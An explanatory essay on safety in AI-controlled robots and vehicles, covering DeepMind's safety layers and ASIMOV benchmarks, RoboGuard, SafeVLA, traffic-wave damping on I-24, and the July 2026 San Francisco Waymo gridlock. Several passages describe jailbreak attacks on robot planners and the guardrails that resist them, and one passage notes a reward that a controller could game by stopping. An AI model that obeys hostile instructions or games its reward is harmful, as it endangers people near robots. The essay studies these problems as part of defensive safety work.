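In the next layer, the model reasons before acting. It writes out what it predicts will happen and then chooses an action, which gives it a chance to detect that a pan is hot or that a shelf will tip. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* shows a video of a child near an electrical socket, in which the model identifies the risk of a shock and puts the last moment for intervening at 3.5 seconds. An engineer can read this reasoning afterwards, and it explains more than a list of joint commands would. But the text does not control the motors, so the gripper may still close on a knife's blade after the model correctly writes that the robot should hold it by the handle.

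The last layer is conventional software that limits the robot's motion, for instance to avoid collisions. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes the model "triggering" such low-level systems when needed. This is weaker than the arrangement in a well-designed factory cell, where the safety controller runs all the time, because a system that the network has to trigger won't help when the network fails to detect a hazard. DeepMind sells models rather than complete robots, so the strength of this layer depends largely on the company that builds the robot.

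DeepMind compares its safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering holes in the others. Like redundant sensors and processors, the layers back each other up only if they fail in different cases. A refusal and a written warning from the same model are likely to fail in many of the same cases. A force limit fails in different ones, but it doesn't protect against hazards such as bleach.

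Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the document that sets out the model's uses and limits, forbids safety-critical work, including anything where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. DeepMind also states that the model's feature for detecting people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a manufacturer cannot count it towards the performance levels that industrial robots have to meet.

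### The ASIMOV benchmarks

DeepMind measures semantic safety with a series of tests called ASIMOV. To build the first, in March 2025, researchers used generative models to turn real scenes and hospital injury reports into hazardous situations. A model has to judge whether an action is acceptable, and its score is the share of answers that match people's judgements. The best result with a constitution was 84.3%. The score gives equal weight to approving a dangerous action and refusing a harmless one.

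ASIMOV-2.0, from later in 2025, added video. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* describes how short narratives were turned into realistic images and clips in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. The model has to spot the risk and decide when to step in. Another part concerns the robot's own body. In one item, the robot has a simple clamp and must not lift anything that would swing out of its grip, and the model has to point to a safe place to hold the object. Every model tested in 2025 broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, the physics and the image together.

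The newest ASIMOV versions test models that send commands to other software. Parada (2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic in July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed in November and measures resistance to hostile instructions.

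DeepMind reported the highest score so far for Gemini 4 Argon, a general model that resisted 99.5% of such attempts, compared with 82% for ER 2. 凤凰网科技 describes these as ASIMOV-Jailbreak results, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not identify the 99.5% as a score on that benchmark. The figure is also not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz. Argon's failure rate of 0.5% is much lower than ER 2's 18%, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

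Low scores on written or filmed scenarios are more informative to a developer than high ones. A model that cannot recognise in a clear picture that bleach is next to food is unlikely to avoid putting it there. Even a model that passes this test may still fail on a robot, because the bottle's label faces the wall or the action model misses the intended shelf by ten centimetres. The scenarios are also selected to contain hazards, so the percentage of correct answers is not a rate of accidents per hour. Estimating that rate would require running robots in real kitchens and counting accidents, which raises the same problem of rare events that Kalra and Paddock described for cars.

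### RoboGuard's check on each plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, a guardrail that operates outside the language model that plans a robot's actions. The operator writes general rules in plain language, and the robot supplies a map listing the objects and places it has found.

A separate language model works out what the rules mean in that particular place. It never receives the user's instruction, so a hostile user cannot talk it round directly. If one rule is to keep emergency exits clear and the map contains a fire door labelled door_2, the model might write:

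□ ¬ park(door_2)

The square means "always" and the hook means "not", so the formula means that the robot must never park at door_2. It is written in temporal logic, which can also express order, such as "do not wipe the sink until the blender is out of it".

The rest of the check is ordinary mathematics. An algorithm compares the proposed plan with the formulas, and if they conflict, it looks for a plan that satisfies every formula and stays as close as possible to what the user wanted. This is similar to the F-16's filter, but it works on a list of actions instead of a stick command.

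Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real robot against hostile instructions designed to be as damaging as possible. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, and the robot did about as well as before on safe plans.

RoboGuard still leaves up to one unsafe plan in forty. Its logic guarantees only that the plan obeys the formulas, which a language model wrote from a map produced by a perception system. If the map omits a fire door, no formula protects that door. RoboGuard also checks actions such as "go to door_2" but not the movements that carry them out. It would therefore fit between DeepMind's reasoning model and its action model, but it would not detect the arm knocking over a vase during an approved action.

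### SafeVLA's limit on average cost

SafeVLA puts the safety constraint into the training of the action model itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used constrained reinforcement learning, in which the robot earns rewards for completing its task and separately runs up costs for unsafe events such as hitting furniture or disturbing fragile objects. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer would subtract a fixed penalty for each collision and hope to have picked the right size. Here the engineer sets a limit on the cost:

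maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ b

E stands for the average over many attempts, and b is the limit. The training process finds the size of the penalty, λ, by itself, by working with the quantity

E[total reward] − λ·(E[total cost] − b)

Training adjusts the policy to increase this quantity. It also raises λ when the average cost is above b and lowers it when the cost is below b, though never below zero. The penalty on a policy that exceeds the limit therefore keeps growing until its average cost comes down to b, while training can focus on the task when the policy is well within the limit.

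The researchers deliberately filled simulated homes with awkward situations, such as blind corners and clusters of breakable things, and had a robot on wheels find objects and pick them up. They compared the result with a strong earlier method that had no cost limit:

| Task | Average cost per attempt, earlier method | Average cost per attempt, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 |
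| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Overall, the safety cost fell by 83.58%. The robot also completed slightly more tasks than before, although people often assume that making a robot safer makes it less useful. In the hardest task, it still averaged a safety cost of about 8 per attempt.

The averages also don't show how the harm is distributed. With b set at 1, a policy meets the limit if every attempt has a cost of 1, or if 99 attempts have a cost of 0 and the hundredth has a cost of 100. The average also covers only the homes used in training. In a home with a glass staircase or a crawling baby, the true average could be far above b, and the robot would not detect this.

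A run-time check applies to each plan or command separately, so it can block a dangerous one no matter how many attempts came before, provided its rules and map cover the danger. Training can reduce harms that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can't guarantee that any particular attempt will be safe. There is a good case for using both. A policy trained to be careful would trigger the run-time check less often, leaving fewer chances for the check to freeze the robot halfway through a task.

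### Filters on the movement itself

Some semantic rules can be expressed as geometric constraints, which a barrier-function filter can enforce on every command. For example, "keep bleach away from food" becomes a minimum distance between two objects. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a filter like this in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*. A language model is given a list of the objects in a room and identifies what would be unsafe, such as holding a cup of water above a laptop or tilting the cup. The filter then treats the space above the laptop as an obstacle while the robot holds the water. The team tested it on a real arm in a kitchen, with a person steering and with a learned controller, but not with a vision-language-action model.

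*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier-function filter to vision-language-action models. On simulated tabletop tasks with extra obstacles, the filter raised the obstacle avoidance rate by 59%. It also raised the task success rate by 17%, because an arm that hits something often fails at its task. The filter deals only with collisions, so it would not stop a robot from misusing bleach.

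Hansen and Xu report a much blunter intervention in DeepMind's 2026 humanoid demonstration, where ER 2 stops the robot when a person comes near and lets it resume once the area is clear. ER 2 beat ER 1.6 and other companies' leading models on DeepMind's tests of detecting people and following safety instructions. The announcement does not give the number of stops, the person's distance from the robot or the failure rate. A learned model decides when to stop, so the system lacks the mathematical guarantee of a barrier function.

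## Stop-and-go waves on a ring road and on Interstate 24

Safety filters, force limits and plan checkers each act on one machine at a time, so traffic can go wrong even when they all work. The simplest example involves no software. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama's team in Japan reported an experiment in which about 20 people drove round a circular track, each following the car in front. The track had no junctions, lane changes or obstacles, but the cars still bunched up, and a patch of slow traffic moved backwards round the circle as drivers left it at the front and others joined at the back. Traffic engineers call this a phantom jam, or a stop-and-go wave. On a busy motorway such waves waste fuel and make people brake hard for no visible reason.

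### How a small dip in speed grows

Drivers respond to both the gap in front of them and changes in the speed of the car ahead. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) combines a standard model of each response. In the Bando model, the driver accelerates towards a preferred speed that depends on the gap. In the follow-the-leader model, the driver matches the speed of the car ahead and accepts any gap, however small, once the speeds are equal. When Piccoli simulated 22 cars on a ring using the combined model, stop-and-go waves appeared and persisted.

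For small changes around a steady flow, the combined model comes down to one equation:

dv/dt = β(k·s − v) + α(v_ahead − v)

Here v and s are the changes in the driver's speed and gap, and v_ahead is the change in the speed of the car in front. The number k is how much faster the driver wants to go for each extra metre of gap. The constant β measures how quickly the driver moves towards that preferred speed, and α measures how strongly the driver reacts to a difference in speed between the two cars.

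Suppose the speed of the car ahead rises and falls in a regular rhythm with frequency ω. The follower's speed then swings in the same rhythm, and the ratio of the two swings is the gain:

gain² = (β²k² + α²ω²) / ((βk − ω²)² + (α + β)²ω²)

A line of identical cars has string stability if the gain is never above 1. Multiplying out the formula gives 2βk ≤ ω² + β² + 2αβ. Slow disturbances, with ω close to zero, are the hardest to satisfy, and they leave this condition on the driver:

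k ≤ β/2 + α

A driver who stays one second behind the car ahead has a k of 1 per second, because each extra metre of gap allows one more metre per second of speed. Suppose this driver takes about a second to adjust (β = 1) and hardly reacts to differences in speed (α = 0.08). The right-hand side is then 0.58, which is less than k, so the condition fails and a disturbance that repeats about every 10 seconds grows by about 10% at each car. Staying two seconds behind would halve k to 0.5 and make the line of cars stable, as would a sharper response to the car ahead. The equation leaves out reaction time, which makes real drivers less stable than the equation predicts.

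A driver would hardly notice slowing 10% more than the car ahead, but the effect compounds along a line of cars. If one driver slows by 1 m/s, the twentieth car behind slows by 1.1²⁰, or 6.7 m/s, which is almost a stop if the line was moving at 7 m/s. If each car instead slowed 10% less than the one ahead, the twentieth would slow by only 0.12 m/s. Mobileye's distance rule allows either outcome, because it sets a minimum gap but not how smoothly a car responds when the gap is larger.

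### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the Japanese experiment with one car whose speed a computer could control. A trained driver steered this car throughout. They spaced 21 cars evenly round a single-lane ring 260 m long, and used 22 for the last run. University of Arizona employees drove the other cars, with instructions to drive as if in rush hour, stay safe and catch up whenever a gap opened. The instruction to catch up kept them from smoothing the traffic themselves, but probably also made waves more likely than among relaxed drivers. A camera in the middle of the ring tracked every car, and a device in each car recorded its fuel use.

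A wave appeared within three minutes in every run, and the team let it continue for at least 45 seconds before trying to remove it. All three methods are based on the idea that a car holding the average speed of the traffic covers the same distance as its neighbours without repeatedly braking and accelerating as they do.

In run A, an observer chose the speed, and a controller called FollowerStopper held it unless the gap to the car ahead became too small. When both cars were moving at the same speed, the controller began to slow at a gap of 6 m and commanded a stop at 4.5 m. When its car was closing in at 3 m/s, those distances rose to 15 m and 7.5 m. In run B, a trained person did the same job by watching the speedometer. In run C, a computer worked without an observer, averaging the car's speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, and driving up to 1 m/s faster than that average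 when the gap was long. Engineers designed all these rules by hand.

The table compares traffic during the first wave with the best stretch under control.

| Run | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: computer, speed from observer | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
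| B: person, speed from observer | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C: computer alone | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

Run A is the best evidence that the controlled car caused the change, because the team kept adjusting the car's target speed. At 6.5 m/s the wave weakened, and at 7.5 m/s, which matched the traffic almost exactly, it nearly disappeared. At 8 m/s the target was faster than the traffic, so the car kept catching up with the one ahead and slowing down, and the wave came back. Returning to 7.5 m/s damped the wave again, but it reappeared after the driver took over. The figures in the table make the result look better than it was, though. The best stretch lasted 55 seconds, and the second stretch at 7.5 m/s reduced the spread of speeds only to 1.14 m/s.

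The 14% rise in throughput is much weaker evidence. The highest flow in run A, 2,133 cars an hour, came after the team had switched the controller off. Perhaps flow rose because the drivers were getting used to the track.

Run C is the closest to driving on an ordinary road, where nobody outside the car tells it the right speed. The controller removed the first wave, but another formed while it was still active, and it had to damp that one as well. Final throughput was 2.5% lower than during the original wave, and well below the 2,160 cars an hour that the ring had carried before any strong wave formed. Stern and colleagues attribute the weaker damping to the controller's reliance on the car's own measurements.

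In Run B, a patient person who knew the average speed halved the spread of speeds and cut fuel use by 22%. Smoothing traffic therefore does not require a fast computer or a neural network, at least on a ring. A ring is a favourable setting because it has only one lane, so nobody can cut in, and because the wave comes back to the controlled car on every lap.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities working with carmakers, tried the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The highway carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go traffic in most rush hours. The test used 100 cars, a mix of Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s, according to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024). People steered the cars while computers set the speed. The team expected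 the cars to make up 1% to 3% of the traffic.

A central server planned speeds for the whole stretch. It used purchased traffic data that was about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes, and corrected it with reports that each test car sent every second. The server set target speeds that slowed the test cars slightly before they reached a queue, whereas human drivers who see space ahead tend to speed up until they reach the next queue. Where a queue was standing still, the server planned a longer zone of gentle slowing, partly using reinforcement learning.

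A controller in each car used the target to control the car's motion. On the Toyotas it could command acceleration directly, but on the other two models it could only change the settings of the factory adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on an open road and a set gap behind another car. The controllers were interchangeable, so the team could use one day's data to choose which one to run the next morning. That was practical for an experiment of this size, but it makes the week harder to analyse as a single test.

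The researchers measured how the test cars affected drivers who had no part in the experiment using I-24 MOTION, a set of 276 high-resolution cameras on tall poles along 4.2 miles of the road. Software tracks every vehicle from camera to camera and reconstructs its path.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, explain the hand-designed controller, which ran on one of the Toyotas. It calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest:

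a = min(a_safe, a_target, a_anticipate)

The safe value keeps the car slow enough to stop if the car ahead brakes to a halt. It uses the same stopping distances as Mobileye's rule but leaves out the response time. The target value moves the car towards the server's speed or, without a connection, towards an estimate based on the recent speed of the car ahead. When the car ahead brakes, the anticipating value is the gentlest response that would still avoid a collision if the braking continued at the same rate.

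Because the controller takes the lowest value, traffic smoothing can never override the safety calculation. The team proved that the car avoids collisions if it starts at a safe distance and nobody cuts in dangerously. But the calculation needs a measured gap, and the radar lost the car ahead several times during the experiment. This can happen on a bend or a slope, or when the other car is too far away. The controller then takes the last known gap and gradually increases it, so that the car doesn't drop back and stay out of radar range. This also raises the speed that the safety calculation allows while the car cannot measure the gap, and the safeguard in that case was the person in the driver's seat.

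### Training the learned controller

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) covers the learned controllers that the team deployed on the highway. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes one design and its training in detail.

Building an accurate simulation of a whole highway is slow, so the team replayed real drives. In each training run, a simulated car at the front copied the speeds of a car recorded on I-24. The learning car followed it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. The team tuned those drivers so that waves grew among them below 18 m/s. Training used 50-second pieces of only four drives, chosen because they contained waves, and six other drives were kept for testing.

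The network is tiny compared with the models that drive robotaxis. It has four layers of 64 units and took about six hours to train. Its inputs are the car's own speed, the speed and distance of the car ahead, and the server's target speeds at four points up to 1 km down the road. It outputs an acceleration. During training it received this reward at every step:

reward = −0.06·(average fuel use) − 0.02·(acceleration)² − 0.6·(1 if the gap is outside its limits) − 0.005·(gap/speed)

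The fuel term averages over all 25 cars, so the network is also rewarded when the cars behind use less fuel. With that term alone, the network could score well by stopping, because a stopped car uses little fuel. The last two terms discourage this by penalising gaps that are too long, and the third also penalises gaps that are too short.

Two fixed rules override the network. If the gap exceeds 120 m or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer, the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s². If it would reach the car ahead within six seconds, it brakes at 3 m/s². This second calculation adds a margin to the car's own speed, so the rule also applies when the two cars are moving equally fast. At 30 m/s it enforces a gap of at least 30 m. The reward penalises breaking either limit, so the network learns to stay between them.

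Thirty metres is not enough for the worst case that Mobileye's rule considers. If the car ahead brakes from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² and the controlled car can brake at only 3 m/s², the controlled car needs a gap of about 94 m even with an instant response. Lichtlé and colleagues chose the numbers by rule of thumb and added a further safety layer before putting the controller on a real car. They were also exploring a version in which the network sets only the cruise-control speed and the factory system keeps the distance. This version is attractive because the carmaker has already tested the factory system.

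In simulation, with the network controlling one car in 25, the fuel economy of the whole line improved by 4% to 20%, depending on the drive. The drive with the most waves gained the most. Without the server's old and coarse traffic data, the gain on that drive was still 17%, so the data helped only a little.

### Measured results on the highway

The clearest published measurement comes from one car in one wave. On the morning of 16 November, the Toyota with the hand-designed controller drove towards Nashville in the third of four lanes. Hayat and colleagues compared the speeds of vehicles ahead of it in that lane, which it could not have influenced, with the speeds of those behind it. The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² over the 1,400 m ahead and 9.4 m²/s², or 52% lower, over the 400 m behind. The same wave passed undamped through a lane without a controlled car.

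These percentages are smaller than the 81% in run A on the ring, and the gap is wider when both experiments are compared on the same measure. The ring-road figure is the reduction in standard deviation, while the highway figure is the reduction in variance, which is the square of standard deviation. The standard deviation on the highway fell by about 31%.

The effect also fades with distance:

| Stretch behind the car (m) | Change in speed variance, compared with 1,400 m ahead |
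|---|---|
| 200 | −58% |
| 400 | −52% |
| 600 | −52% |
| 800 | −41% |
| 1,000 | −22% |
| 1,200 | −11% |
| 1,400 | +5% |

So the variance did not fall over the full 1,400 m behind the car. The paper's introduction places the halving "over 1.4 km behind" the car, but its table gives that length for the stretch ahead. A fair summary is that one car roughly halved the variance for about 600 m in its own lane, while it passed through one wave. The driver may also have contributed. The controller could not engage below 20 mph, and when it disengaged in very slow traffic, the driver followed its commands by hand.

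None of this shows that 100 cars smoothed the whole road. A congested lane might hold 30 cars in 600 m, so even if the smoothing cars' effects simply added together, covering the whole lane would take about one smoothing car in every 30, just above the share the team expected. Showing an effect on the whole road would mean comparing days with and without the test cars, but traffic also varies from day to day with weather, crashes and demand.

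*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (brainai-pro.pages.dev, 2025), a second-hand summary of the Berkeley researchers' account, reports energy savings of 15% to 20% around the cars running learned controllers. Even if that figure is right, it applies to traffic near those cars, not to Interstate 24 as a whole.

### How automated cars follow in ordinary traffic

The I-24 cars ran software written to smooth traffic, but Lee and colleagues point out that commercial systems mostly aim at safety and comfort. A comfortable response is gentle, which means small values of β and α in the string-stability condition. A gentle system will therefore amplify disturbances unless it also keeps a long gap.

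*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) reviews experiments consistent with this, in which commercial adaptive cruise control responded late, kept cautious gaps and made disturbances grow. In one set of experiments, disturbances were more likely to grow at low speeds.

Lyu and colleagues studied more than 10 million four-second recordings of one vehicle following another, with both human drivers and automated systems leading and following. The recordings come from several public datasets, including data from Waymo, Lyft and cars on cruise control. The team fitted a standard car-following model to each recording to get realistic settings for simulated traffic. The automated cars generally accelerated and braked more gently than human drivers.

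How closely they followed depended on speed. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), automated cars left more time between themselves and the vehicle ahead than people did. At 20 and 30 m/s they left less. This matters for capacity because the flow in a lane is

cars per hour = 3,600 / average headway in seconds

where the headway includes the time the car's own length takes to pass. If the average rises from 2 seconds to 2.4, the lane carries 1,500 cars an hour instead of 1,800. In the study's simulations, adding automated cars therefore reduced the flow at 10 m/s and increased it at the higher speeds. The gain arrives where it is least useful. Once a road is congested its traffic is slow, and in that state a lane with only automated cars carried less than any other mixture the study plotted.

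The stability results also depend on speed. The team simulated lines of 100 vehicles and divided the swing in speed at the back by the swing at the front. In the mixtures that amplified the swing most, one line in twenty had a ratio of about 3.5 or higher at 10 m/s. That threshold fell to about 1.4 at 20 m/s and below 1.05 at 30 m/s. A ratio of 3.5 over 99 followers means the swing grew by an average of only 1.3% per car, which is far less than the 10% in the worked example and too small to notice in a test of two cars.

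Human drivers amplified disturbances at 10 m/s too. At the higher speeds, most human drivers and most automated cars damped them, but automated cars failed to do so more often. The order of the cars also mattered, because small amplifications compound across several automated cars in a row, while human drivers between them can interrupt the build-up. A lane reserved for automated cars would group them together and so compound their effect on disturbances, whether they damp or amplify them.

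The disturbances that grew were slow, repeating about every minute or longer at 10 m/s and nearly every ten minutes at 20 m/s, so a short track test would miss them. Lyu and colleagues recommend testing automated cars against slow changes of speed, and improving how they respond to the car ahead instead of lengthening their gaps. Longer gaps would reduce road capacity and might not stop the disturbances from growing.

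These results do not measure the robotaxis of 2026, because the Waymo and Lyft data date from around 2020 and both companies have had years to change their software. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the apparent effect of speed may come from the road, since the fast driving was largely on highways and the slow driving was elsewhere. Their simulations also have only one lane. In a city, traffic lights break up long lines of cars before small gains can multiply far, and jams depend at least as much on which streets the cars take.

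### The gap that damping needs

A car can hold a steady speed behind an unsteady one only if it has extra space ahead. Suppose the car ahead drives 5 m/s below the average speed for 10 seconds. A car following at the average speed gets 50 m closer, so it must start with 50 m more than its minimum gap. The gap reopens when the car ahead speeds up again. On the ring, the large gap was temporary because little speed variation remained once FollowerStopper had removed the wave, but on a highway new waves keep arriving from further ahead.

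Lichtlé and colleagues found the same trade-off with the learned controller. When they let it open longer gaps, it saved more fuel but fewer cars got through.

On a road with several lanes, other drivers move into the gap ahead of a controlled car. Lichtlé and colleagues added lane changes to their simulation, with probabilities based on data from I-24. In the drive with the most waves, the improvement in fuel economy fell from 20% to 15% with one car in 25 controlled, and from 29% to 19% with one in ten. The drivers who cut in also used road space that would otherwise have stayed empty, so throughput was higher with lane changes than without, but still 5% lower than with no controlled cars. On the two calmest drives, lane changes increased the fuel savings.

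Each car that moves in also immediately shortens the gap, and the controlled car has to drop back to restore it, which invites another driver to move in. Stern and colleagues add that lane changes can set off new waves, although the space a driver leaves behind can damp a wave in the lane they left. On I-24, a close cut-in could make the controller switch off, as it can with ordinary cruise control, and the driver then rebuilt the gap by hand, whereas a driverless car would have to handle the cut-in itself.

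## Fleet routing and the San Francisco gridlock of July 2026

Stop-and-go waves form among cars on a single road, but a city can also jam because too many cars head for the same few streets. A fleet may be especially prone to this, because its cars share maps, traffic data and routing software. During a night of gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets, but most of them got stuck after traffic had broken down. Many people still blamed them for the gridlock.

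### The night of the fireworks

San Francisco usually launches its Independence Day fireworks from a barge near Treasure Island, and spectators watch from a waterfront served by several rail and ferry lines. For the country's 250th anniversary, the city launched them from the Golden Gate Bridge instead. The neighbourhoods near the bridge have no rail service and few high-capacity buses, as Kucera (2026) points out in the opinion piece *Lack of Good Transit is the Real Culprit*. A spokesman for the mayor quoted in KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* said more than 100,000 people came. The bridge closure removed one route out of the area, and ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), relaying NBC News, also mentions unplanned road closures.

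Fifteen minutes before the show, the city's transit agency was telling people to travel another way because its express shuttles were full and stuck in traffic. By 9 pm, 66% of Uber's drivers in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, were moving at 10 mph or less, which Uber counts as gridlock. That figure comes from an Uber letter described in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026).

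Leaving was worse. Drivers in the Marina, the district east of the Presidio, said they were at a standstill past 1:30 am, according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*. One bus passenger told KQED that her bus took 45 minutes to travel less than a block, while car drivers around it ignored traffic laws.

Waymo confirmed that some of its cars got stuck in gridlock in the Presidio. Many drove away once the traffic cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. The company declined to say how many. Mission Local (2026) reports that stalled robotaxis also blocked the tow trucks sent to fetch them.

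### Evidence from photos and posts

Estimates of the number of stuck cars come mostly from spectators. One man who filmed the jam counted about 20, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Videos cited by NBC show at least a dozen, and KQED published a spectator's photo with a caption reporting more than 30 in the show's only parking area. These counts may include some of the same cars. "Dozens" is a reasonable estimate, but nobody outside Waymo can give a total.

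Rose Peterson filmed her Waymo driving over a lit firework. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* reports that her car caught fire, but ABC7 San Francisco reports that it did not and that another, empty Waymo did. BGR also attributes the gridlock to dead batteries, whereas Waymo says the cars were already stuck in traffic when their batteries ran down.

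In a letter to California's transportation secretary, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that Waymo's cars struggled with the crowds even before the fireworks began (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*). By the end of the show, he wrote, they were stuck in traffic lanes, blocking key streets and trapping city shuttles. He was more tentative about the controls that let emergency workers move a robotaxi by hand, citing "reports" that they did not work as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

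### How much of the jam the fleet caused

Waymo's cars were probably a small share of the traffic. If a fifth of the 100,000 visitors came by car, three to a car, they brought about 6,700 cars. Even 100 Waymos would add 1.5% to that. The city's transit agency said its system could not handle the crowd, and its shuttles were stuck before the show began.

A few cars can still severely disrupt traffic if they stop in the wrong place. Barmann reports that a line of stalled Waymos blocked Edie Road, which connects to a roundabout in the Presidio. Uber's letter argued that when an area has few ways in and out, a few obstructions can affect the whole network. Uber competes with Waymo, but its argument is sound. On a single-lane road, a car with a dead battery may block all traffic until a tow truck reaches it, whereas a slow queue still lets some cars through.

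Driverless cars may also be worse than human drivers at getting out of a blocked queue. At a public hearing in March, Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, said that when Waymos are travelling in a long line and the first one doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". A human driver might follow an officer's gesture or squeeze past on the verge. A robotaxi may need remote help, which was harder to get that night because many people in the area had lost phone service.

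The fleet therefore seems to have been caught in a jam that would have happened without it, and then to have prolonged it on particular streets. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, wants the state to consider banning Waymos from the streets during major events, but he called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". Measuring how much the cars contributed would require knowing when each one stopped and how much traffic was still moving past it. Waymo has the logs, but according to Kucera it does not share data on its fleet's performance with the city.

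### Fifty cars on a dead-end street

A prank in 2025 is a clearer example of demand concentrating cars, because heavy traffic from other vehicles wasn't a factor. At dusk, about 50 people gathered on a dead-end street in San Francisco and each ordered a Waymo at the same time. The organiser, software engineer Riley Walz, called it the first "Waymo DDoS", after the attack in which many computers overload a website with requests.

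The prank took place in July 2025 near Coit Tower on Telegraph Hill, according to Hoodline's *So-Called 'First Waymo DDoS' Attack Came from Same Tech Prankster* (2025). It is often dated to October, but the 12 October post by Walz that SFist (2025) reproduces was written after the event.

Nobody got in the cars. They left after about ten minutes and charged each person a $5 no-show fee, Walz wrote in posts quoted by The Independent. Waymo eventually disabled rides within two blocks until the next morning. Fortune (2026) also reports the overnight suspension but omits the two-block limit, which makes the response sound broader than it was.

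Each car did what its passenger had asked. The problem was visible only when the cars were considered together, since 50 cars with 7 m of road each need a queue 350 m long. Walz thought the effect was probably similar to a big concert letting out, and praised Waymo's handling of it. But the company stopped taking orders only after the cars had arrived. Stopping that late delays traffic by a few minutes on a street with a way out, but in the Presidio, cars that had already entered the crowd could not easily leave.

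### Why everyone choosing the fastest road is slow

Route choice can concentrate cars, just as pick-up requests can. Suppose 2,500 cars must cross a city by one of two roads. Road A is short but narrow, and takes 10 + x/100 minutes when x cars use it. Road B is long and wide, and always takes 30 minutes.

If fewer than 2,000 cars use A, it is faster than B, so more drivers switch to it. They stop switching when A carries 2,000 cars, because both roads then take 30 minutes and the short road saves nobody any time. Traffic engineers call this a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by changing route.

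A planner would put fewer cars on A. The total travel time is

x(10 + x/100) + 30(2,500 − x)

and it is lowest at x = 1,000. Those 1,000 cars take 20 minutes and the other 1,500 take 30, for an average of 26. The selfish outcome is worse because each driver on A ignores the delay to everyone else. When A carries 2,000 cars, one more driver spends 30 minutes on the road and adds a hundredth of a minute to 2,000 other trips, or 20 minutes in total. The real cost of that trip is therefore 50 minutes.

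Now suppose a robotaxi company tries to help by sending its whole fleet along B. If it has 500 cars or fewer, nothing changes. As its cars leave A, other drivers who had been using B take their places, until A is back at 2,000 cars and 30 minutes. Only a larger fleet uses up the supply of drivers who can refill A:

| Fleet cars, all on B | Other cars, all on A | Minutes on A | Average minutes, all cars |
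|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 750 | 1,750 | 27.5 | 28.25 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 25 | 27 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 20 | 26 |

In this example, a fleet's restraint helps no one until the fleet makes up more than a fifth of all traffic. Above that share, other drivers get faster trips, but the fleet's own passengers still take 30 minutes. A company that competes on journey time therefore has little reason to restrain its fleet voluntarily.

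### When considerate routing makes traffic worse

*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) analyses the general problem theoretically, with supporting numerical experiments. In the model, human drivers minimise their own travel time, while each automated car minimises its own travel time plus the delay it causes to others. On a road that takes t(x) minutes with x cars, this sum is t(x) + x·t′(x), where t′(x) is the extra time one more car adds to each trip. Yi and Wei derive conditions under which such cars reduce the total travel time, leave it unchanged or increase it.

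The last, surprising case can occur in a small network. Two routes cross a town. The northern one starts on a narrow street and ends on a wide road, and the southern one starts on a wide road and ends on another narrow street. Each wide road takes 15 minutes, and each narrow street takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it. A short link with no travel time joins the two narrow streets, creating a third route that uses both. A ring road takes 35 minutes.

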